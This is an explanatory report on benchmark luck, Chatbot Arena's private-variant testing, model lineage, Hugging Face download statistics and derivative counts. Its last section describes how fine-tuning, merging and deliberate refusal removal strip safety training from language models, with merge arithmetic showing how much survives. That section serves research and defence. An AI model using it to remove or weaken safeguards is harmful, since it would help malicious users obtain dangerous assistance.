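The GSM8K maths test has 1,319 questions. Suppose a model would solve 70 per cent of all problems of this kind. Its score on these particular questions has a standard error of

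√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1319) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points

Now suppose people test N models that are all equally good, and that their errors are independent. On average, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by

1.26 × m(N)

where m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Models tested | m(N) | Average excess of the best score, in points |
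|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 |

The best of 100 models would therefore score about 73.2, although none has a true score above 70. Averaging several tests reduces the effect, but with six independent tests, each with this standard error, the best average out of 100 would still be about 1.3 points too high. That is enough to reorder the top of a ranking where people resubmitted models to gain a fraction of a point.

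Merged relatives do not have independent errors. They share much of their weights and answer the same questions, so they tend to get the same ones right. A set of questions that happens to suit one merge also suits its relatives, which leaves less room for any of them to stand out by luck. If every pair of models has errors with correlation ρ, the average excess becomes

1.26 × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

If two independent models are each right 70 per cent of the time, we would expect only one of them to be right on 42 per cent of the questions, or about 554. If two related models differ on only 111 questions, the correlation between their results is 0.8, and the excess for the best of 100 such models falls from 3.2 points to 1.4. Unrelated models also get many of the same questions wrong, so 3.2 is probably too high for them as well.

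The shared part of the error doesn't disappear, however. The same 1,319 questions may overstate the ability of a whole family of models every time. When people merge the top-scoring models, the new models give mostly the same answers as their parents and keep part of the score their parents got by luck. The next round of selection can then inflate scores further.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

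Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, has no fixed list of questions to leak. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could still select the best of many tries. They examined records of about 2 million paired comparisons, called battles on the site, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They acknowledge that most of them worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the site.

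Before a release, a developer could enter several unnamed variants, see their scores, and publish only one of them. The team collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, plus another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. A model's answer about who trained it can be wrong, so these counts are approximate.

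The site calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ:

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ), and score = 1000 + 400 log₁₀ θ

Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest measured score. Testing 20 variants raised that score by about 50 points, equivalent to winning 57 per cent of votes against an average variant. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which is inconsistent with this result.

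The gain depends on how much the variants really differ. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If a developer submitted 50 identical variants, the best would score 14.3 points too high, using m(50) = 2.25. The paper's formula, √(2 ln N) times the standard error, gives 17.7 points because it overstates the maximum for samples of this size. In their reply to the paper, Arena's operators put the effect at about 11 points, so the two sides are fairly close on how much luck alone contributes.

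Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree more about variants of different quality. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the paper's examples, the highest-scoring of 50 would score about 47 points above the average, but roughly 43 of those points would reflect a real difference in how often voters prefer it. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as a distortion, while Arena replies that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

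The 43 points are mostly useful to someone choosing a chatbot, provided that person likes the same things as Arena's voters. They are more misleading when comparing developers, because a company that tested 27 variants had many more chances to get a high score than one that tested a single model.

The team also tried private testing on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

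### Unequal data and silent removals

Developers also receive users' prompts when their models take part in battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent. They put the share for open models at 29.7 per cent for those under custom licences and 8.9 per cent for those under permissive ones. Arena objected that the true share for open models was 40.9 per cent, but the paper's two categories add up to 38.6 per cent, so this part of the dispute is mostly about how the models are labelled.

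Some models appeared far more often than others. The highest daily rate was 34 per cent of battles for both Google and OpenAI, compared with 3.3 per cent for Reka, a small AI company. These rates come from small samples. OpenAI's comes from one day when GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the team recorded. Luck probably inflated the rates, since the team reported each developer's highest.

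Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included about 88 per cent of the open models and 80 per cent of the proprietary ones. A retired model's rating is based on older prompts, and the mix of prompts keeps changing. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025.

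The team simulated four models under a changing mix of tasks to see whether this could affect the ranking. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order. But the team invented the win rates, so the simulation does not show how inaccurate Arena's actual ranking was.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues then tested whether access to Arena's data could help a developer rank higher. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

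| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The team concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would not show whether a model had become better at conversation, so some of the improvement could be useful elsewhere. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an automated judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain in live voting.

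Some of Arena's prompts repeat, which makes old data more useful. Of the prompts the site sent to Cohere in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word among those it sent in January.

In October 2026, Arena reported that its researchers had trained FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image generator, on 5 million votes from the site, also using written scoring criteria. The model rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. This shows that training on Arena's votes can help a model win more of them, but not how much a language model would gain.

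### Llama 4 Maverick and the new rules

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Users were confused because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had customised the version on the site, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters, and it was different from the version people could download.

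The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version, which entered at about 32nd place. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that they were changing their policy. The experimental version's high rank did not require contamination, because voters did prefer its answers, but that rank did not apply to the weights Meta had released.

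When *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out later that month, Arena's operators said they published only the score of the model a developer released. This answer disappointed Willison because it did not address developers who test dozens of variants and release the highest-scoring one. In the longer reply, Arena said that any developer could test variants privately, as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

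LMArena did change some of its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes, and the site keeps a public list of retired models. New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck in the earlier ones. If the site keeps 3,000 old votes and adds 2,000 new ones, an error of 11 points shrinks to about 7. Newer rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* address the Maverick problem by requiring the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ.

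Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three. The September 2025 policy did neither, so developers could still test multiple variants and receive the results privately.

### Predicting a score from a model's relatives

A derivative's score may reflect its parent more than its maker's work. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tested how well lineage predicts performance, using 2,934 models and about 21,000 questions from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They identified each model's parents from its model card and, for merges, from the mergekit settings file when there was one.

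Their simplest method averages the results of a model's relatives on each question. A more complex method, matrix factorization, represents each model and each question as a list of numbers, m and x. It predicts the probability of a correct answer as

σ(m · x)

where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The software fits these lists to known results, while a penalty proportional to ‖m₁ − m₂‖² for each pair of directly related models keeps their lists similar. The team compared both methods with a neural network that knew each model's size, architecture and type, but not its parents. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

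| Method | Qwen2.5-7B family, 18 test models | All families, 200 test models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Matrix factorization with lineage | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Size, architecture and type only | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Across all families, relatives' results alone account for about 27 per cent of the variation in scores, which is the square of 0.523. Some of that comes from size, since a derivative usually has as many weights as its parent. The network without lineage did surprisingly badly for a method that was given every model's size, so comparing against it may make lineage look more useful than it is. The results for the Qwen family are less certain because there were only 18 test models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 0.719 runs from about 0.38 to 0.89.

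Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and merging change how well a model follows instructions more than they change its complex reasoning. In the Qwen family, the correlation between a model's score and the average score of its relatives was 0.612 on MuSR, which tests reasoning with long puzzles, but only 0.175 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Across all families, the correlations were almost the same (0.379 and 0.373), so the evidence for this difference is weak.

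A derivative inherits so much from its parent that its improvement over the parent is more informative than its rank. The improvement is also easier to measure, because correlated errors largely cancel when two related models answer the same questions. In the GSM8K example, with 111 differing answers, the standard error of the gap between parent and derivative is 0.8 points, compared with 1.8 for two independent models. A two-point gain over the parent is therefore fairly good evidence of a higher true score, unless the developer picked that derivative as the best of many.

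### The model map

Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, compared models without using test answers. They gave 1,018 models the same 10,000 short texts and calculated the logarithm of the probability each model assigned to each text. A model's 10,000 values serve as its coordinates on a map. The team first subtracted each model's average and then each text's average. With the adjusted values written as q, the distance between two models is related to their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

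2 × KL(i, j) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / 10,000

KL divergence measures how differently two models assign probabilities to text, and it is zero if they are identical. The team reports it in bits per byte of text.

Models from the same family mostly clustered together. The nearest neighbour of Meta's Llama 3 8B was another upload of the same model, at a divergence of 0.000005. Nine of its ten nearest neighbours had Llama 3 in their names, and the tenth-nearest was only 0.33 away. The six nearest neighbours of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model were DeepSeek models, at 0.19 to 0.87, and the nearest non-DeepSeek model was a Mistral model at 1.36. Purpose also mattered. Google's coding model, CodeGemma 2B, was closest to other companies' coding models.

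Oyama and colleagues found that 42 dimensions captured 90 per cent of the variation in the adjusted values, so the models differed in fewer ways than their number suggests. Close relatives at the top of a leaderboard are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models, since their scores may all come from one parent. But the map uses ordinary text, and a small change in how a model writes its answers can still affect its benchmark score a lot.

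### Which rankings include derivatives in late 2026?

No current ranking tests almost any submitted model for free, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did.

| Ranking | Basis | Who may enter | Small developers' derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Users' votes | Publicly available models that the site agrees to test | Rare |
| Artificial Analysis | Benchmarks run by the company | Models the company chooses | Rare |
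| OpenRouter | Amount of text processed | Models that a provider hosts on the service | Some |
| Community Evals | Benchmark scores submitted by users | Models on the Hub | Possible |

Arena accepts open-weight models, but under LMArena's September 2025 rules each one must be included in battles and receive at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. Models with high scores also appear in more battles. In the battles that Singh and colleagues recorded in early 2025, the public models came from 17 companies and research institutes, and none came from an individual hobbyist. Some were derivatives, such as the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 models, which were made from Llama 3.1. The October 2026 entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* include another model from a large company, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max.

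Artificial Analysis combines its own benchmark results into an index. Its staff choose the models, and hobbyists can't submit theirs through an open queue. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models hosted by many companies and ranks the models by how much text they process. An individual's fine-tune can appear if a company decides to host it, as several made for role-play have. But price and a few heavy users can affect this ranking, so it is weak evidence of a model's ability.

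Hugging Face's replacement for its old leaderboard is the most open to small developers. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), published on 4 February, announced that benchmark datasets on the Hub could have their own leaderboards. A model's scores are stored with its files, and the benchmark's page collects them automatically. Users can submit results for other people's models by proposing changes to those files. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the system keeps a history of these changes. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, participating benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE, a very difficult exam with questions from many fields.

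A merge by an unknown developer can therefore appear beside a large company's model, but somebody has to run the tests first. People can again choose which results to submit and how to run the tests, a problem the Open LLM Leaderboard was meant to solve. Hugging Face gives a verified badge to results that others can reproduce. The badge helps against mistakes and invented scores, but a contaminated model will get the same high score every time, and so will the luckiest of 100 merges if the tester uses the same questions.

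## Which derivative models do people find and use?

Most derivative models on the Hub have hardly any users. The most downloaded ones are often compressed or repackaged copies of well-known companies' models, and few are merges like those that filled the Open LLM Leaderboard. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, and published figures for the same site differ widely depending on what they count.

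### Family trees on the Hub

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed the metadata of 1.86 million models, including image and speech models. They built family trees from the "base_model" tags, which uploaders sometimes leave empty. Models that a company trained separately from each other, such as the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, belong to different families.

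IBM's Granite 3.1 has one of the smaller trees, with 147 models over five generations. The original model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantizations and five are fine-tunes. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have descendants. Quantizations seldom do, because people who want to train a model further usually start from the full-precision weights.

Most lineages are short. The team found 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent. Only 40,922 of these fine-tunes, or 21 per cent, had a recorded grandparent, and 10,965, or 6 per cent, had a recorded great-grandparent. A few families reach a depth of nearly 40 generations. The team measured depth using only the first-listed parent of each merge.

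Fine-tunes are very unevenly divided among parents. If parent i has nᵢ fine-tunes, the number of sibling pairs is

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / 2

Laufer and colleagues found almost 120 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent model, compared with the 860,000 or so there would be if each parent had ten fine-tunes. Their count means that the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings, so anyone looking for a fine-tune of a popular model has a very long list to choose from.

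The team also calculated the "structural virality" of each family, the average number of links between any two of its members. If everyone builds directly on the original model, any two derivatives are two links apart, while long chains of derivatives raise the average. Many families had low values, so they mostly spread outwards from one central model. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off.

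### Why siblings resemble each other

To compare models, Laufer and colleagues turned each one's metadata into a list of numbers, v, with one number for each term, such as a licence or a language. The number is higher if the term is rare on the Hub. The similarity of two models is then

vᵢ · vⱼ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

which is 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

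As expected, models from the same family were more alike than models chosen at random. But siblings were also more like each other than like their parent, which would not happen if each fine-tune changed at random. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes three at random. Each child still matches its parent on seven traits, but two siblings match on only about five. If both children make the same three changes, they match each other on all ten. The fine-tunes on the Hub must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

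Training software may be one reason. Some programs write a model card automatically, so two fine-tunes can look alike because their makers used the same program. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards that contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

The comparison covers models' descriptions, not their weights, so siblings with nearly identical metadata may still give different answers. It also excludes adapters, quantizations and merges. Excluding merges gave every model a single parent, which made the trees easier to analyse. Laufer and colleagues note that merges are considerably rarer on the Hub than other kinds of derivative, despite their prominence on the leaderboard.

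### Changes in licences, languages and documentation

In about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84 per cent of the changes followed that order. Derivatives tended to move away from licences with restrictions, such as those for Gemma and Llama, towards Apache 2.0 and various Creative Commons licences, even where the parent's licence may not have allowed it. They suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Default settings in training software, or carelessness, could also produce this pattern.

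Fine-tunes also list fewer languages than their parents, and the language they keep or add is usually English. More than 75 per cent of the models that list any language include English, while Chinese, the next most common, appears on 4.4 per cent. Makers choose which languages to list, so the tags may omit some that a model handles well. A Qwen fine-tune trained on English examples, for instance, may still answer well in Chinese.

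A parent's model card is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About a third of all models on the Hub have no card, though models with recorded relatives nearly always have at least a short one. Someone comparing hundreds of sibling models may therefore have little to go on besides their names, download counts and likes.

### What a download records

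The simplest download count includes every request for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Lambert and Brand use this definition and warn that automated tests and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. A test server that fetches a fresh copy 100 times a day adds about 3,000 downloads in a month, while a company that fetches the model once adds only one download, even if it serves the model to a million customers.

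The Hub does not record all use of models. Cloud companies often keep their own copies, and people can get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Someone who sends requests to a hosted model does not download anything. Lambert and Brand give the example of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which reached 27.2 per cent of the open-model text processed on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, without a comparable number of downloads.

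Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to remove some of the repeated downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day, so the test server would add about 30 a month instead of 3,000. They also left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. In some analyses they counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models. The program vLLM, for example, automatically downloads Meta's small OPT-125M for its own tests.

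The one-year limit also removes real use. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct came out in July 2024, and in May 2026 it was still the most downloaded model in its size class on Lambert and Brand's list, with 152.4 million downloads. Some of those downloads surely came from people who wanted to use it.

The two teams disagree about OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues consider its figures skewed because it has a limited set of users and favours models that have no API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand consider all the usage data strongly correlated with Hub downloads. The broad shift from American to Chinese models appears in both sources, but the leading companies differ. In early 2026, Qwen had by far the most downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models on OpenRouter.

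### How concentrated are downloads?

Every published count shows that a small minority of models receives most of the downloads, but the counts differ on how small that minority is. The first row of the table comes from Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, and the next two come from Longpre and colleagues. The last comes from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by the technology analysts at theCUBE Research.

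| Group of models | Share of all models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| "Top 200" | 0.01% | 49.6% |
| Top 200 of each week, June 2020 to August 2025, combined (2,875 models) | 0.15% | 49.6% |
| Models with at least 200 downloads (851,000 models) | 45% | 97.6% |
| Most-downloaded repositories, August 2026 | 1.5% | 99.2% |

The first two rows give the same percentage for very different numbers of models. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. The combined lists contained 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face seems to have mistaken this for a single list of 200 models. If so, its report overstates the concentration by attributing those downloads to 200 models instead of 2,875.

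The last two rows cannot describe the same set of downloads, because if the top 1.5 per cent of models had 99.2 per cent of downloads, the top 45 per cent could not have only 97.6 per cent. Repeated requests could explain part of the difference. Automated systems tend to fetch the same few popular models, so downloads would look more concentrated in a count of every request than in one that allows each user one download a day. The two counts also end a year apart.

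The figures for little-used models also differ. Hugging Face reported in March that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, while theCUBE Research put the share at 85.6 per cent in August. The August report probably used a different counting method, since new uploads are unlikely to explain such a jump. Longpre and colleagues had already found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025. For those to make up only 14.4 per cent of the Hub a year later, the Hub would have had to grow from roughly 2 million models to about 5.9 million.

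Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in 2026. People tend to like a model when it is new and in the news, whereas downloads of a useful component can grow for years without much discussion. For example, when Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most-downloaded model on the Hub was a detector of explicit images, which websites can build into their moderation systems.

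### Who passes models on

Longpre and colleagues also examined who publishes the models people download. The table gives each type of publisher's share of downloads among the 2,875 models in their combined weekly lists.

| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Users without an affiliation | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
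| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Unaffiliated users' share rose from about 17 to 39 per cent. Most of the increase came in 2023, soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator for which thousands of people made adapters in particular artistic styles. Models that generate text received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, so the table does not show that independent developers' language models have become as popular as large companies' models.

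Many of the busiest publishers only quantize other people's models or convert them to new formats, and train none of their own. Three such accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received more than 22 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. lmstudio-community, which serves users of LM Studio, an application for running models at home, had 16.4 per cent by itself. DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models it republishes, had 9.6 and 4.6 per cent under their own names.

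Longpre and colleagues class lmstudio-community as an online organisation, and the 22 per cent covers only recent models, so these downloads are not simply part of the unaffiliated users' 39 per cent. Republished copies are also common among the most popular individual models. Judging by their names, at least five of the ten most-downloaded models from that year were archived, converted or quantized copies, including 4-bit versions of a small Llama and a small Qwen.

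Many users can't run a new model until someone republishes it in a smaller or converted form. Republishers therefore influence which models people try when they choose which ones to convert.

Downloads of a quantized copy mostly reflect demand for the original model, because the copy is meant to behave like it. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to the original model's developer. This method better shows whose training people rely on, while crediting the account that hosts the files better shows whom people trust to supply them. When a fine-tune substantially changes a model's behaviour, neither method separates the original developer's contribution from the fine-tuner's.

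### Counting Qwen's derivatives

Alibaba's Qwen has more recorded derivatives than any other family, but published totals range from about 113,000 to more than 300,000. Hugging Face gave two figures in March 2026. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, quotes a third figure from Hugging Face's August report. That month, Fortune (2026) published Alibaba's own figure from an emailed statement.

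| Date | Number of derivatives | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | More than 113,000 | Derivatives of the Qwen family on the Hub |
| March 2026 | More than 200,000 | All models on the Hub that tag Qwen |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Derivatives of Qwen-based models on the Hub |
| August 2026 | More than 300,000 | Models that Alibaba attributes to Qwen's "ecosystem" |

The two March figures may differ partly because some accounts republish other developers' models. Unsloth, a community account, uploads quantized copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning, many of them made from Qwen models. If someone trains one of these copies and names it as the parent, the new model's "base_model" entry points to Unsloth rather than Alibaba. A count of direct children would miss the new model, but a search for all models tagged Qwen could find it. By August, Unsloth had become the third-largest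 source of derivatives on the Hub, behind Qwen and Google.

Constellation Research also quotes about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. That rate would add 27,000 to 31,500 models between the two reports, but the total rose by more than 38,000. The difference may be because the March data were a few weeks old when Hugging Face published them, or because the counting rule changed. If the August total grew at the quoted rate, it would pass 170,000 by late November.

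Alibaba's figure is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month. Alibaba may be counting models on other sites or several generations of descendants, and it has an interest in reporting a large number. Its claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months is also hard to compare with other data. That averages more than 500 million a month, while Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million downloads of Qwen language models in February 2026. Growth, other types of model and downloads from other sites may each explain part of the gap.

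Comparisons between companies are safer when one organisation has counted all their derivatives the same way. In Hugging Face's August report, Google had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta, of which roughly 32,000 came from Llama.

None of these totals shows how many people use the derivatives. Lambert and Brand are stricter and count a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its parent is on their list of language models. They also leave out copies in GGUF and a similar format, MLX. Their count gives a better idea of which models developers build on, but it excludes many of the files that ordinary users download.

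### Does a higher rank bring more downloads?

A high leaderboard rank clearly made models more likely to be used in merges. Automerger took its ingredients only from the top of the leaderboard, and people who merged models by hand often did much the same. It is harder to establish whether a high rank also attracted ordinary users. Laufer, Longpre, Lambert and their colleagues did not test this, so their data can show only whether rank and use changed together.

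Merges made up a small share of downloads even when they filled the top of the leaderboard. In the sample from Longpre and colleagues, their share was 3.8 per cent in 2023, 1.4 per cent in 2024 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. The share of quantized models rose from 1.1 to 12.2 per cent over the same period. The sample includes merged image models, though, and covers only models that were among the 200 most downloaded in some week, so a 7-billion-parameter merge could have gained several thousand users from its leaderboard rank without appearing in the sample.

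The yearly figures also show little sign that the leaderboard's closure in March 2025 reduced the use of merges. Most of the fall in merges' share of downloads had happened by 2024, and the share barely changed in 2025, though the leaderboard was closed for most of that year. The number of merges uploaded could still have fallen sharply without affecting this share.

The effect of replacing the leaderboard's tests in June 2024 is also unclear. Lambert and Brand's data show an unusual jump in derivatives that month, but they attribute it mostly to spam that passed their five-download filter. A Qwen model led the new ranking at its launch, so if developers had simply followed the ranking, Qwen's share of new derivatives should have risen at Meta's expense. Instead, Meta's share kept growing until August, after the release of Llama 3.1. Lambert and Brand consider the release of Qwen 2.5 in September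 the turning point for Qwen.

Over longer periods, performance and downloads have moved together. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena in December 2024, and Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads about eight months later. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use, because people choose the best model by default. But Chinese companies were also releasing many more models at the time. Qwen came in many sizes, and six of its small models had as many downloads in February 2026 as six other leading developers combined.

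Size seems to matter more than rank in many cases. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, although the highest-ranked models are usually much larger. To compare models of similar size and age, they divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most-downloaded model in its size class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

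One way to compare models' popularity is to divide each model's downloads since release by a benchmark, the tenth-highest download count in its size class over the same number of days after release. After 180 days, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as its benchmark. The ratios for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 throughout, even though they come from two developers known for very capable models and were compared only with other large models.

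Timing makes it harder to isolate the effect of rank. Hugging Face cites *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, a 2025 study by Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, as finding that engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average after its release. A new model usually receives its first benchmark scores during those weeks, so publicity from the release could bring in users whatever the model's rank.

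Downloads can continue much longer than this attention does. DeepSeek's text-recognition model, DeepSeek OCR, had 9.4 million downloads in its first 60 days and another 12 million in the next 120. The daily average fell fairly gently, from about 157,000 to 100,000. DeepSeek OCR was an unusually successful model from a large company, so downloads of a typical derivative may fall much faster.

A better test would use a change in rank that had nothing to do with the models themselves. The correction of the leaderboard's mathematics scores in early 2025 was such a change. Researchers could compare the models that rose with similar models that stayed where they were:

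effect = (change in log downloads of models that rose) − (change in log downloads of models that did not)

If rank attracts users, the first group's downloads should have grown more. The weekly download history that Longpre and colleagues released covers this period. But the leaderboard closed soon after the correction, so there would be only a few weeks of data. Many of the models also had too few downloads to measure a change reliably.

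## What happens to a model's safety training when others fine-tune or merge it?

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to decline harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless. A merged model inherits its refusal behaviour from the models it combines. Some people also remove refusals on purpose, and by March 2026 users had uploaded about 12,000 such derivatives to the Hub, most of them compressed copies. Developers have tried three main defences: filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, training models to withstand tampering, and testing a worst-case fine-tune before release. Filtering has held up best, but the evidence comes from fairly small models and one area of biology.

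### Why refusals are easy to lose

Safety training can change a model's behaviour a lot while hardly changing its weights. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained Google's Gemma 3 1B to refuse harmful prompts written to trick it. Its refusal rate rose from 28.7 to 88.0 per cent, although only about 0.1 per cent of the changes to its weights were larger than 0.002. When the team used 9,000 training examples instead of about 262,000, only 0.002 per cent of the changes were that large, and the model still refused 77 per cent of the prompts.

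Later training can easily reverse such small changes, and the usual fine-tuning loss does nothing to prevent this. If none of the example answers is a refusal, the loss does not penalize the model for becoming less likely to refuse.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several other explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Some researchers found that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of a reply, and others that it depends on a small part of the weights. A third group describes "elasticity", in which a model quickly slips back towards its earlier behaviour because pretraining used so much more data than safety training. The fine-tuning data also matter, including how closely they resemble the safety training data. More than one of these explanations may be right.

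Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities and that a little more training can bring hidden abilities back.

The best-known early warning was *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). At the time, Meta was releasing its Llama models, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

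Newer tests confirm that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training with some kinds of data, but not all. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 400 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B, which answered 20 per cent of them. Adding a fine-tune made from general instruction data raised this to 28 per cent. Adding a coding fine-tune instead gave 24 per cent, a rise small enough to be chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid safeguards meant to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology.

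### What a merge inherits

Whether a merge keeps its safety training depends partly on where that training sits in the family tree. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and s the change made by safety training. Suppose someone averages the safety-trained model with another fine-tune of the same pretrained model, which has changed by d and never had safety training. The result is

θ₀ + s/2 + d/2

so only half of the safety change remains. If both models are instead fine-tunes of the safety-trained model, with changes d₁ and d₂, the result is

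θ₀ + s + (d₁ + d₂)/2

and s remains in full unless the later changes work against it.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined a version of the first case by merging the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B with their pretrained versions. As the pretrained share grew, scores on a test of toxic language got worse and settled near the pretrained model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the pretrained model. That is a fair point about knowledge, but a merge that follows instructions well and seldom refuses could be more useful to a malicious user than a pretrained model that only continues text.

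Merging in a model that does not refuse harmful requests has a larger effect. Hammoud and colleagues gave an early demonstration in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. According to Ma and colleagues, Hammoud's team used an automatic classifier to judge merged models' answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts, and found that merging without regard to safety made an aligned model less safe. As a remedy, the team generated safety examples and used them to optimise each new merge.

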